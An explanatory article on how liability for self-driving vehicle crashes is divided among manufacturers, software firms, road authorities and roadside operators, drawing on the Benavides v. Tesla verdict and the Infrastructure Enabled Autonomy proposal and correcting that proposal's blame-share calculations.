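# Dividing liability for self-driving vehicle crashes between the vehicle and the road

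## What responsibility, blame and liability mean after a crash

Liability for self-driving vehicle crashes is the area of law and policy that determines who pays when such a vehicle injures someone or damages something. A self-driving vehicle is one whose automated system does all the driving for at least part of a trip, with no person supervising. In an ordinary crash, the driver at fault or the driver's insurer usually pays. When there is no driver, the claim moves to the companies that built the vehicle and wrote its software. It may also extend to those responsible for things outside the vehicle that it relies on, such as lane markings, traffic signals, map data and, on some roads, cameras and radars on poles that report what lies ahead. The United States has no federal statute on how to divide liability among them. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes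 a patchwork of state law and conventional tort law (the law of civil wrongs), under which courts may continue to decide the question case by case.

People tend to use the words "responsibility", "blame" and "liability" loosely, and an invented crash helps to separate them. A self-driving car is travelling on a highway at night. The road authority, the public body that owns or maintains the road, has hired a company to run sensors along the verge. A van stalls in the right-hand lane. The nearest roadside sensor misses it, so the car receives no warning. The car's own radar picks up an echo from the van, but the software discards it as clutter, the sort of return that a bridge or a signpost gives. An electronic sign over the road should be showing a hazard warning, but it lost power three weeks ago and nobody has repaired it. The car hits the van and injures the man inside.

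Under the usual legal test, a failure is a cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened but for that failure. The car would have slowed down if the roadside sensor had detected the van, and it would have braked if the software had kept the radar echo, so both failures pass the test. A crash can have any number of but-for causes, and the test cannot show how much each one mattered relative to the others.

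Functional responsibility is the duty to make part of the driving task work, such as sensing, deciding or braking. It exists before anything goes wrong, and contracts, technical standards or engineering practice may determine who holds it. In the example, the roadside company is responsible for detecting obstacles from the verge, the manufacturer for the radar and its software, and the road authority for the sign. A party can fail in this duty without contributing to the crash. If the car's cameras cannot read overhead signs, the dark sign did not affect the car, even if the authority had neglected it.

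A blame share is the fraction of one accident that someone attributes to one component or party, and the shares of an accident add up to one. If the car could read signs after all, a court might assign 0.5 of the blame to the manufacturer, 0.3 to the roadside company and 0.2 to the road authority. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it does not have to match those shares. The road authority could pay nothing for its 0.2 share because of sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a public body only where the law allows it, and an insurer with no share of the blame could pay the whole sum.

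### Who might have to pay

Eight kinds of party could receive a claim after a crash like this one. Each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The vehicle as a product: brakes, steering, on-board sensors, choice of suppliers, warnings to users |
| Software developer | The automated driving system: how it interprets sensor readings and what it does next |
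| Fleet operator | Where and when the vehicles run, their upkeep, and any staff who assist them remotely |
| Owner | Upkeep, updates and modifications of a private vehicle |
| Road authority | Road surface, markings, signs, signals and lane closures |
| Roadside operator | Sensors, computers and data links along the road; it may be a public body or a company |
| Network provider | The mobile or radio link between vehicle and roadside, with its coverage and delays |
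| Insurer | Nothing on the road; it sets the terms and price of cover and handles claims |

One organization can hold several of these roles. If a robotaxi firm writes the software, owns the cars and runs the fleet, a dispute that would otherwise have three defendants has one. A public body that runs its own roadside sensors is both the road authority and the roadside operator.

The table leaves out the human driver, and whether it should depends on the level of automation. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018) summarises the usual scale, which comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the person still performs the driving task with help from the system, so the driver belongs in the table. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task, but at Level 3 it may ask the person to take over, so the driver belongs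 in the table for only part of a trip. If the request comes too late, or the person fails to respond, both manufacturer and driver may face a claim. Greenberg Traurig reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for this reason. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within set operating zones, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The driver does not belong in the table in those cases, although a remote operator may.

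Paying for harm is also separate from being held responsible for a traffic offence. From July 2026, a California law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance directly to the manufacturer or operator when a self-driving vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The notices can affect decisions about permits, but they don't compensate injured people.

### From blame to money

Most of the claims come from two bodies of law. Negligence is carelessness that the law makes someone pay for. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. In the van crash, a negligence claim against the road authority would depend largely on whether the authority knew about the dead sign during those three weeks and how quickly a reasonable authority would have repaired it.

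Product liability concerns three kinds of defect. A design defect affects every unit, as when software discards radar echoes from stationary vehicles. A manufacturing defect affects only units that were built incorrectly, such as a car with a faulty radar. A failure to warn means the seller did not properly disclose a danger or a limit. Depending on the state and the legal theory, strict liability may apply, which means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

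What counts as a defect is open to argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. Under either test, courts judge the product by the state of knowledge when the company made it.

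Comparative fault reduces a claim by the claimant's own share of the blame. If the van driver suffered $1 million of harm and a court put 10 percent of the blame on him for leaving his hazard lights off, he could recover at most $900,000. Many states also bar recovery entirely when the claimant's share exceeds a set limit. In Florida, a claimant more than 50 percent at fault for their own harm recovers nothing in a negligence action (FindLaw, *Florida Statutes Title XLV. Torts § 768.81. Comparative fault*, 2025, subsection 6).

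The remaining terms apply when several parties are at fault. Suppose the van driver did nothing wrong, his loss is $1 million, and the shares of fault are 0.5 for the manufacturer, 0.3 for the roadside company and 0.2 for the road authority. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so he collects $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000 from them respectively. If the roadside company is bankrupt, he does not recover its $300,000. Under joint and several liability, he may collect the full $1 million from any one of them, most likely the manufacturer, which has the money. The manufacturer can then seek the others' shares from them.

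That second claim, by a party that has paid the victim against others who contributed to the harm, is called recourse. It moves the risk of a bankrupt or immune wrongdoer from the victim to whoever paid first, and insurer-first schemes depend on it. The same three blame shares can therefore leave the parties owing very different amounts under different rules. A manufacturer deciding whether to rely on someone else's roadside sensor will care which rule applies at least as much as how blame is shared.

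### A worked case: Benavides v. Tesla

A real case of apportionment shows how responsibility, blame and liability relate. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, so McGee was still the driver and had to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked SUV that two people were standing beside. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

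McGee settled separately with the claimants, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Tesla had often blamed the driver in earlier litigation. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the claimant in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla blameless. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom held before the trial that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. The judge pointed to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

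The claimants said that the car lacked a geographic limit that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had given too little warning of the system's limits. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) answered that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

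McGee's admission shows that his inattention was a but-for cause of the crash, but not that it was the only one. The point about other 2019 cars is stronger, though it bears mainly on the braking theory. The argument about the geographic limit depends on whether McGee would have looked for his phone at all on a road where Autopilot would not switch on, and his testimony gave the jury some reason to think he might not have.

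On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million. Tesla's 33 percent share comes to about $42.6 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* breaks the damages down by claimant.

| | Jury's total | Driver's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0m | $39.5m | $19.5m |
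| Dillon Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| Compensatory damages | $129.0m | $86.4m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | $200.0m | none | $200.0m |

Tesla therefore owes about $242.6 million, which most reports round to $243 million. The jury assessed punitive damages to punish Tesla alone, so they are not reduced to its 33 percent share. To award them, the jury had to find intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the rest of the case required.

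Tesla does not owe the driver's $86.4 million share because Florida uses several liability. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), the court enters judgment by each party's percentage of fault. A defendant may ask the jury to assign fault to someone who is not a party to the case, provided it pleads that fault and identifies the person. The driver, McGee, was not a party. His settlement does not normally lower Tesla's share either. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019) explains that Florida has had no such set-off in most tort cases since 2006, when the legislature largely abolished joint and several liability. Under full joint and several liability, Tesla would have owed the claimants all $129 million and could have pursued McGee for his share, though it would probably have recovered little.

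A manufacturer sued over the van crash in Florida could use the same rule against the roadside company. Every percentage point of fault that the jury shifted to that company would reduce the damages the manufacturer owed, and the injured man would have to collect that money from someone else.

In a new Florida case, the result would also depend on who was suing. Under a rule dating from 2023, a driver who was 67 percent at fault for his own injuries would recover nothing. The Benavides case began in 2021, when Florida still had pure comparative fault, which reduces a claim but never bars it, so McGee could have claimed 33 percent of any losses of his own. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, and in most states a similar bar would apply to those cases.

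The award is not final, because Tesla is appealing. Judge Bloom denied the company's post-trial motions on 19 February 2026, and Tesla gave notice of appeal on 16 March, according to its quarterly report (Tesla, 2026). The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. Tesla's share of the blame would then affect the punitive damages, because the net compensatory award is the amount after the reduction to 33 percent.

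The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in the appeal, lists the case as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). On 3 September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 still described the verdict as the one exception to Tesla's habit of settling fatal Autopilot cases shortly before trial. Its article, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), reported a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash into a fire truck in California. Such settlements produce no public percentages of fault, which is partly why the Florida verdict gets so much attention.

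Benavides is a limited guide to self-driving vehicles because it concerned driver assistance, and two-thirds of the fault went to the driver. Hanson Bridgett says that when an autonomous truck has no driver, that share falls on the technology. Some of that technology may be in the road, however. In Key Largo, the road had a stop sign and a flashing light, and the jury divided the fault between the driver and the carmaker alone. Other roads may detect obstacles and send data to passing cars, and a 2018 proposal called infrastructure-enabled autonomy would move driving decisions out of the vehicle. This raises the question of how fault and damages would be divided when road equipment detects obstacles, sends data to cars or makes driving decisions.

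## The proposal to move perception and decisions out of the car

In *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy* (IEA), Gopalswamy and Rathinam (2018) proposed a design in which a self-driving car's manufacturer would leave perception to whoever runs sensors along the road, and driving decisions to a third company. They thought liability was holding manufacturers back, because a company that replaces the driver also takes on the driver's liability.

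### Three ways to divide the driving

Gopalswamy and Rathinam start from the ordinary car. Its manufacturer provides the engine, steering and brakes, which in most modern cars are drive-by-wire, or controlled by electronic commands. The manufacturer also provides information about the car, such as its speed or a service warning, and about its surroundings, through features such as mirrors and blind-spot detection. It is responsible for these parts even if a supplier made them. Other companies provide satellite positioning, maps and traffic reports. The driver combines all this into situational awareness, a running account of what is around the vehicle and how it is moving, then decides what to do and is liable for the driving. Driver assistance is a partial exception, because the manufacturer is responsible for functions such as lane-change support. Gopalswamy and Rathinam link this responsibility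 to manufacturers' caution in introducing such functions.

In a self-driving car, the manufacturer takes over situational awareness and decisions, all the time at Level 5 and part of the time at lower levels. Gopalswamy and Rathinam considered decisions the harder problem, because perception involves identifying physical objects, while a driving decision also depends on what other drivers and pedestrians intend to do. They added that machine learning makes it very hard to show in advance that either function will be safe.

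The IEA car has the same automated functions but divides them among three parties. In each row of this table, the party that performs the function is liable for it.

| Function | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | IEA car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, braking and accelerating on command | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Measuring the car's own speed and condition | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
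| Building situational awareness | Driver | Manufacturer | Roadside operator |
| Deciding what to do next | Driver | Manufacturer | Third party |

The manufacturer's column has the same entries for the IEA car as for the ordinary car, which is the purpose of the design. The device that makes the decisions is usually inside the vehicle, so the decisions are still made in the car, but the manufacturer is no longer responsible for them.

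### One trip through an equipped corridor

IEA works only on equipped roads or lanes, and a person drives the car everywhere else. Gopalswamy and Rathinam had urban commuter routes in mind, where traffic is dense and few people drive for pleasure. These routes would also carry ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

Suppose a commuter drives into such a corridor and accepts the offer of automated driving. The in-car device registers with the nearest roadside sensor pack and starts sending it the car's data, such as speed and location. The pack has a computer, a radio, a power supply and several kinds of sensor, which may include radar, ordinary and thermal cameras, and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). The computer combines the sensor readings into one description of the surrounding traffic and sends it to the in-car device.

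The device then chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lane. It sends the commands to the drive-by-wire system through a standard software interface, and the car carries them out. As the car moves, the device connects to one pack after another. Near the end of the corridor, the commuter takes the wheel again if alert enough; otherwise, the car parks in a designated spot.

On the SAE scale this is closer to Level 4 than Level 3, because the car has somewhere safe to go if the driver does not respond. A company must still judge whether the driver is alert, and Gopalswamy and Rathinam do not say which one. If a drowsy driver takes over and crashes a minute later, the company that made the judgement could face a claim.

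The corridor needs three levels of communication:

- Level 1 is the short-range wireless link between a pack and the moving devices near it. Wi-Fi, 5G or a dedicated vehicle radio could provide it.
- Level 2 connects neighbouring packs, probably by optical fibre.
- Level 3 connects the packs to cloud computers, which help with heavy calculations such as classifying objects.

Gopalswamy and Rathinam compare the arrangement to a mobile-phone network. Each pack works like a phone mast and each in-car device like a phone. Each pack covers one cell of the corridor, where it registers devices and allocates bandwidth to them. A stretch of corridor resembles a city with its own telephone switching office, except that this office runs in the cloud. The comparison explains the hand-offs well but understates the risk. A dropped call interrupts a conversation for a few seconds, while a car that loses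 its link at speed has no information about the traffic ahead unless the manufacturer has kept some sensors on board.

Fixed sensors have advantages. Installers can measure a pack's position exactly, so it does not need satellite positioning, and a mix of sensor types lets it work day and night. The packs can also check their data against data from neighbouring packs and from the cars. Using the cars' data complicates the division of liability, because a car that misreports its speed could introduce an error into the roadside operator's data.

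The packs would also report potholes, accidents and stalled vehicles to the authorities. These reports could help an injured person prove what the road authority knew.

### Who answers for a failure, and who gets paid

Under the scheme, liability for a crash with the stalled van from the earlier example would depend on which part failed. If the roadside pack failed to detect the van, the roadside operator would be liable. If the pack reported the van but the in-car device ordered the car to carry on, the company that supplied the decisions would be liable. If the device ordered the car to brake and the brakes failed, the manufacturer would be liable, as it would be today.

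In the first case, the man in the van could also sue the manufacturer, arguing that a car with its own forward radar would have braked. Under the risk-utility test, that radar would be his reasonable alternative design. Gopalswamy and Rathinam say that, at the extreme, manufacturers need not add any sensors beyond those in production cars. But they also list distance-to-obstacle displays among the features manufacturers already provide, so some IEA cars would have relevant sensors. They give no rule for what the car should do when those sensors contradict the device's command.

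There may also be more than three parties. Gopalswamy and Rathinam expect some businesses to manufacture the packs and in-car devices and others to write applications for the devices. A bad decision by a device could lead to a dispute between its maker and its programmer. If a pack fails to detect a van, the dispute could be between the pack's maker and its operator. If a phone company supplies the Level 1 link, a lost message could make that company a party too.

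The roadside operator would charge each vehicle for its use of the corridor, much as a toll company does. Toll and mobile-phone companies are expected to be the operators and would gain a new service to sell. Device makers and software firms would gain a market that includes warnings for pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary drivers. A manufacturer could partner with a decision company and take a share of the business in line with the liability it was willing to accept. Gopalswamy and Rathinam expect manufacturers to benefit most. They don't estimate the usage charge, which would have to cover the operator's new liability as well as its equipment.

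The 2018 paper mentions "autonomy as a service" as an added benefit, in which people could still own their cars and buy automated driving when they wanted it. A later book chapter (Gopalswamy 2021, *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy*) presents this as the business model to which the design leads. The chapter also specifies private infrastructure companies, whereas the 2018 paper refers to infrastructure players in general. This matters for injured people because a private operator ordinarily could not rely on sovereign immunity, as a public road authority may be able to, though it could go bankrupt.

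### What the Texas A&M group built

Graduate students at Texas A&M tested parts of the idea over the next few years. In *Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy Acting as an Intelligent Transportation System for Autonomous Cars*, Burch (2018) steered a small electric car around an indoor test area using two sensor packs on tripods. The packs located the car by its colour, planned a route around obstacles, and sent steering and throttle commands by radio. Each pack also calculated a confidence score, based partly on the car's apparent size and position in its image, and the pack with the better score controlled the car. On a straight path the car stayed within 12 cm of its intended line.

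Burch also measured how long each control cycle took. The average was similar whether one pack kept command or the two packs exchanged it, and a t-test found no significant difference. But the cycle times varied much more when the packs exchanged command. A t-test compares averages, and on a real road the longest delays would matter more than the average.

In Burch's design, unlike the 2018 proposal, the packs made the decisions themselves. The design had no third-party device, so Burch described control, liability and cost as moving to the infrastructure. The thesis also mentions an intermediate approach that Texas A&M was pursuing, in which a fully equipped self-driving car receives a second estimate of its position from the roadside. The car's own system then combines the two estimates or chooses between them.

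Ravipati (2019), in *Vision Based Vehicle Localization for Infrastructure Enabled Autonomy*, worked on locating a car from roadside cameras. The first test simulated three packs and a car moving at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h), with nothing blocking the view. The error in the car's estimated position grew as the car moved away from a camera, and repeated runs suggested a spacing of 90 to 100 m between packs. At that spacing, each kilometre of road would need ten or eleven packs, and a car travelling at 100 km/h would change packs roughly every three and a half seconds.

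Field trials followed, using two packs with cameras 25 to 30 m above the ground. Cameras sway at that height, which disturbs the calibration used to convert points in the image into points on the road. Ravipati therefore also used the images to measure how far the car was from the centre of its lane. A Kalman filter, a method for combining uncertain measurements, merged these results with readings from the car's satellite receiver and motion sensors. It produced 50 position estimates a second, which were most accurate while the car was in a camera's view.

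In this version, a computer in the vehicle made the decisions, but Ravipati wrote that the design leaves manufacturers responsible only for drive-by-wire. That would be true only if another company supplied the computer and took responsibility for the on-board sensors that contributed to the position estimate.

Nayak (2019), in *Development of Vision-Based Response of Autonomous Vehicles Towards Emergency Vehicles*, used a similar installation at the university's RELLIS campus. The software detected emergency vehicles in roadside video and sent their positions to a self-driving car, and Nayak developed a lane-change response for the car. A later project page by Nayak (2021), *Infrasturcture Enabled Autonomy (IEA)*, describes roadside units that take over path planning as well as perception. The work used a Lincoln MKZ and short-range radio links between the car and the roadside and from one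 roadside unit to the next.

One research group has variously assigned the decisions to a third party's device, the roadside packs and the vehicle's own computer. Each choice would send a claim over a bad decision to a different company. The prototypes could not show how these companies would deal with one another, because the same university group built both the roadside equipment and the in-car systems. They tested whether roadside equipment can locate and guide a car, mostly in simple conditions, which is a much narrower question than whether it can replace on-board perception in traffic.

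The US National Science Foundation provided $50,000 between July 2024 and June 2025 for a project to assess the market for "smart infrastructure enabled autonomy". The project was in College Station, Texas, where Texas A&M is based, but the award record lists no investigator, so it may not be the same group. The project's description attributes slow adoption mainly to the complexity, unreliability and cost of on-board sensors, and does not mention liability.

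### The elevated-LiDAR design

Jayaweera, Rajatheva and Latva-aho (2018), at the University of Oulu in Finland, independently arrived at a similar design for different reasons. In *Autonomous Driving without a Burden*, they wanted to remove equipment from the car that was expensive and used a lot of power. A rotating roof LiDAR cost about $8,000 at the time, and they cited an estimate that on-board storage and cooling could shorten an electric car's range by as much as 11.5 percent. They proposed putting LiDAR units high above the road and sending the readings by fibre to a central site, where computers would track traffic and plan each car's movements. The nearest unit would then relay the commands to the car.

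The dimensions come from geometry. Each unit holds two fixed sensors, one facing each way along the road, and each sensor has a vertical field of view of 35 degrees and a range of 200 m. The group assumed four lanes of 3.7 m with a 3 m margin on either side, or 20.8 m in total. For a 35-degree field to span that width, the unit must be about 33 m up:

10.4 m ÷ tan 17.5° ≈ 33 m

From that height, a 200 m range reaches about 197 m along the ground in each direction:

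√(200² − 33²) ≈ 197 m

One unit therefore covers about 394 m of road. Covering a kilometre takes roughly two and a half units, or five sensors, whereas Ravipati's spacing implies ten or eleven packs.

Height is also the main practical difficulty. Thirty-three metres is about as tall as a ten-storey building, and Jayaweera and colleagues suggested using skyscrapers in cities and perhaps balloons elsewhere. They acknowledged that tall vehicles could block the view near the edge of a unit's range. By the same geometry, a lorry 4 m high near that edge would hide about 24 m of road behind it, enough to conceal a stalled van. They proposed spacing the units more closely or lowering them, but either change would require more units. They left bad weather and network security for further study.

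The target for processing at the central site was under 100 milliseconds, the same as expected for a computer inside a self-driving car. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. Limiting the fibre to 100 km would keep its delay below one millisecond, so distance matters little compared with computing time. The radio link to the car adds a further delay. All of these figures come from calculations and manufacturers' specifications, not from a working system, and the chosen LiDAR was not yet on sale.

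The car would keep its drive-by-wire controls, a radio and some sensors that send supporting data, but lose the roof LiDAR, the powerful computer and the stored map. Telecommunications companies could build and run the system and charge drivers a fee. Jayaweera and colleagues do not divide liability, but their design would make the task simpler than IEA does, because one operator would handle both perception and decisions. The design would also concentrate risk, because one central site could control cars up to 100 km away and a single software fault there might cause many crashes at once. Some car factories already move newly built vehicles in a similar way, at low speed and on private land.

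Other projects have kept far more of the perception and decision-making in the car. *Enabling automated driving by ICT infrastructure* (Buchholz, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes ICT4CART, an EU-funded project with test sites in Austria, Germany and Italy. Its roadside sensors supplement or duplicate the car's own, and a module in the car makes the driving decisions. Such a car still has its own perception if the roadside data stop, so its manufacturer has less ground for passing liability to the roadside operator.

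| Design | Source of perception | Place of decisions | Functions left to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA as proposed in 2018 | Roadside packs | Third party's in-car device | Drive-by-wire, sensing of its own state |
| Indoor scale model | Roadside packs | Roadside packs | Drive-by-wire |
| Texas A&M field trials | Roadside cameras, with the car's own positioning sensors | Computer in the vehicle | Drive-by-wire, positioning, decisions |
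| Elevated LiDAR | Overhead units | Central site | Drive-by-wire, some supporting sensors |
| ICT4CART | The car's sensors, supplemented by the roadside | The car's driving module | The whole driving task |

### Six questions the proposal leaves open

Gopalswamy and Rathinam finish on a note of caution, with six questions that need answers before IEA becomes feasible:

1. Can manufacturers, infrastructure providers and third-party companies split liability in practice, and will they?
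2. How vulnerable would the system be to cyberattack?
3. Will manufacturers give up the chance to collect and sell the large amounts of data that fully self-driving cars gather?
4. Will manufacturers agree on a common standard for communicating with the roadside?
5. Will private companies invest if they must deal with many local governments along the route?
6. Can anyone clearly demonstrate that IEA is better than a self-driving car that relies on its own equipment?

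Several of these questions concern incentives more than engineering. The third weakens Gopalswamy and Rathinam's expectation that manufacturers will welcome the design, because a company that hands over perception and decisions loses a possible source of income along with the liability. On the fourth, they note that the industry had struggled to agree even on Basic Safety Messages, a much simpler form of data exchange for connected vehicles.

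The sixth question has become harder to answer in IEA's favour. In 2018 the alternative was largely experimental. The NSF project description from 2024 calls ride services and haulage the only viable market for self-driving vehicles, and it mentions hundreds of crashes. But people can use these services, and any roadside system now has to compete with them. Neither Burch nor Ravipati compared a roadside system with a car that had a full set of its own sensors.

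Everything else in the proposal depends on the first question. The three companies can agree by contract how to share their losses, but the contract does not bind the man in the van, who never signed it. Several liability, as in Florida, would come close to the split that Gopalswamy and Rathinam want, whereas joint and several liability could leave the manufacturer to pay first and then seek reimbursement from the other two. The 2018 paper's formula for each component's share of the blame does not account for which rule applies.

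## Calculating each component's share of the blame

Gopalswamy and Rathinam tried to quantify how IEA would affect each company's risk, which they define as the blame a company can expect for the components it is responsible for. Their formula is a standard use of Bayes' theorem. However, their worked example covers only about a ninth of the accidents in their model, and one of its equations is wrong.

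### From component faults to expected blame

"At fault" is an engineering term here, meaning that the component failed to do its job, whether or not anyone was careless.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of components |
| Fᵢ | 1 if component i is at fault, 0 if it is not |
| pᵢ | Probability that Fᵢ = 1 |
| f | One combination of component states, such as (1, 0, 1) |
| s | One outcome, such as "no accident" |
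| Bᵢ | Blame share of component i |
| bᵢ(f, s) | The value of Bᵢ when the combination is f and the outcome is s |

Gopalswamy and Rathinam assume that components fail independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of each component's probability of failing or working. For (1, 0, 1), where the first and third components fail and the second works, it is p₁ × (1 − p₂) × p₃.

After a crash, investigators know the outcome s but may not know which components failed. The expected blame for component i is therefore an average over every combination that could have produced s, weighted by how probable that combination is given the crash:

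E[Bᵢ | s] = Σ bᵢ(f, s) × P(f | s), summed over all f

Nobody keeps statistics on the last term, the probability of f given s, which runs backwards from crash to cause. Bayes' theorem turns it round:

P(f | s) = P(s | f) × P(f) ÷ P(s)

Substituting this into the first line gives the 2018 formula:

E[Bᵢ | s] = [1 ÷ P(s)] × Σ bᵢ(f, s) × P(s | f) × P(f)

P(s | f) is the chance that a given set of failures leads to a given outcome. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, carmakers already study how failures cause harm, and Gopalswamy and Rathinam would take P(s | f) from this hazard analysis. They would take P(f) and P(s) from records of past traffic and component failures. Calculating P(s) from the other two terms would be safer, because a figure from a separate dataset could produce shares that don't add up to one.

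Carmakers have long records for brakes and steering, but IEA-type roadside packs and decision devices have existed only as university prototypes, so their probabilities would be estimates.

### The worked example

The example has three components, with invented fault probabilities of 0.05 for drive-by-wire, 0.1 for situational awareness and 0.3 for decisions. *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also points out that the proposal's only test is a hypothetical case.

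Each of the three components is either at fault or not, which gives eight possible combinations. Components at fault share the blame equally, so if two are at fault, each gets half. Severity depends only on the number of faults, ranging from no accident when there are none to the worst kind when there are three. (Gopalswamy and Rathinam state that outcome sᵢ requires i + 1 faults, but their calculations use i − 1.)

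| Components at fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5985 |
| Drive-by-wire only | 0.0315 |
| Situational awareness only | 0.0665 |
| Decisions only | 0.2565 |
| Drive-by-wire and situational awareness | 0.0035 |
| Drive-by-wire and decisions | 0.0135 |
| Situational awareness and decisions | 0.0285 |
| All three | 0.0015 |

Gopalswamy and Rathinam calculate the shares for accidents with exactly two faults, which have a combined probability of 0.0455. Drive-by-wire takes half the blame in two of the three cases:

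(0.0035 + 0.0135) ÷ 2 ÷ 0.0455 = 18.7%

They print 18.6 percent, a rounding slip. The same steps give 35.2 percent for situational awareness and 46.2 percent for decisions.

The paper doesn't calculate an average over all accidents, but its table provides the data to do so. The probability of at least one fault is 0.4015, and 88 percent of accidents with a fault have only one, in which case a single component takes all the blame.

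| Component | Share given exactly two faults | Share over all accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-by-wire | 18.7% | 10.1% |
| Situational awareness | 35.2% | 20.7% |
| Decisions | 46.2% | 69.2% |

The difference matters most to the company supplying the decisions. If it took 46 percent as its share of all accidents, it would underestimate its exposure by a third. By the same method, the manufacturer would expect almost twice its real share. If accidents with two faults cost far more than accidents with one, each party's share of the total cost would be closer to the first column, but the example doesn't assign costs to outcomes.

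### The printed total for a single owner

Gopalswamy and Rathinam then compare three separate companies with one company that owns all three components. For an accident with two faults, they print the single owner's total blame, their equation 5, as:

(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₁p₃ − 3p₁p₂p₃) ÷ 2P(s₃)

With the example's numbers, this is 0.4955 ÷ 0.091, or about 5.4. That cannot be right, because the shares of one accident add up to one. The single owner's total should be the sum of the three separate expressions, which is:

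2(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₁p₃ − 3p₁p₂p₃) ÷ 2P(s₃) = 0.091 ÷ 0.091 = 1

The printed version includes three terms that don't belong and leaves out a factor of two. These errors don't affect the three percentages, which come from the separate expressions.

The error in the equation affects the argument, because anyone who compared 5.4 for a single owner with a total of 1 for three companies would conclude that dividing the components among companies removes more than four-fifths of the blame. In their closing questions, Gopalswamy and Rathinam describe the framework as showing "how the risk is reduced". With the equation corrected, the total is 1 however many companies share it.

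The same is true before any accident has happened. A manufacturer responsible for all three components has an expected blame of 0.4015, which is the probability of an accident. Under IEA, its expected blame drops by 90 percent to 0.0405, while the roadside operator takes on 0.083 and the decision company 0.278. These three figures again add up to 0.4015, and accidents are just as likely as before.

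Total risk falls only if some component fails less often. This may well happen, for instance because fixed roadside cameras see more than a car's own cameras, but the formula takes fault probabilities as inputs, so its results cannot be evidence that failures become less frequent.

### Adding the data link

The example leaves out the radio link between the roadside and the vehicle, which a self-contained car can do without. If the link has a fault probability of 0.05, the chance of at least one fault becomes:

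1 − (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.4314

Accidents rise by about 7 percent, but the manufacturer's expected blame, as Gopalswamy and Rathinam measure it, falls slightly, from 0.0405 to 0.0396. It falls because the link now shares the blame for some accidents in which drive-by-wire also failed.

Better roadside sensing could offset the risk added by the link. The fault probability of situational awareness would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.053 to bring the total back to 0.4015. With these numbers, roadside perception must fail about half as often as on-board perception before IEA prevents any accidents.

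### How far the shares depend on the assumptions

The assumption that faults are independent is hard to defend for this design, because poor roadside perception should make bad decisions by the in-car device more likely. If decisions fail in 80 percent of the cases where perception has failed, and the three overall probabilities stay the same, the probability of an accident with two faults almost doubles, to 0.088, and the share of drive-by-wire in these accidents drops from 18.7 to 6.8 percent.

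It is also not entirely clear what counts as a decision fault. A device that drives on because the roadside pack reported an empty lane has processed its input correctly. The roadside operator takes all the blame if investigators record only the roadside fault, but half if they also record a decision fault.

Equal blame has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how engineers list the components. Suppose a pack's camera, its computer and the in-car device all fail. The roadside operator's share is one half if the pack counts as one component, but two thirds if the camera and computer count separately. Companies negotiating a contract on this basis would have good reason to argue about the parts list.

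The example also assumes that every fault causes an accident, but most bad driving decisions are harmless. If a decision fault on its own led to an accident only one time in ten, and everything else stayed the same, the decision company's share of all accidents would fall from 69 to 28 percent, and situational awareness would have the largest share, at 49 percent. The general formula can account for this through P(s | f), which the example sets to 0 or 1.

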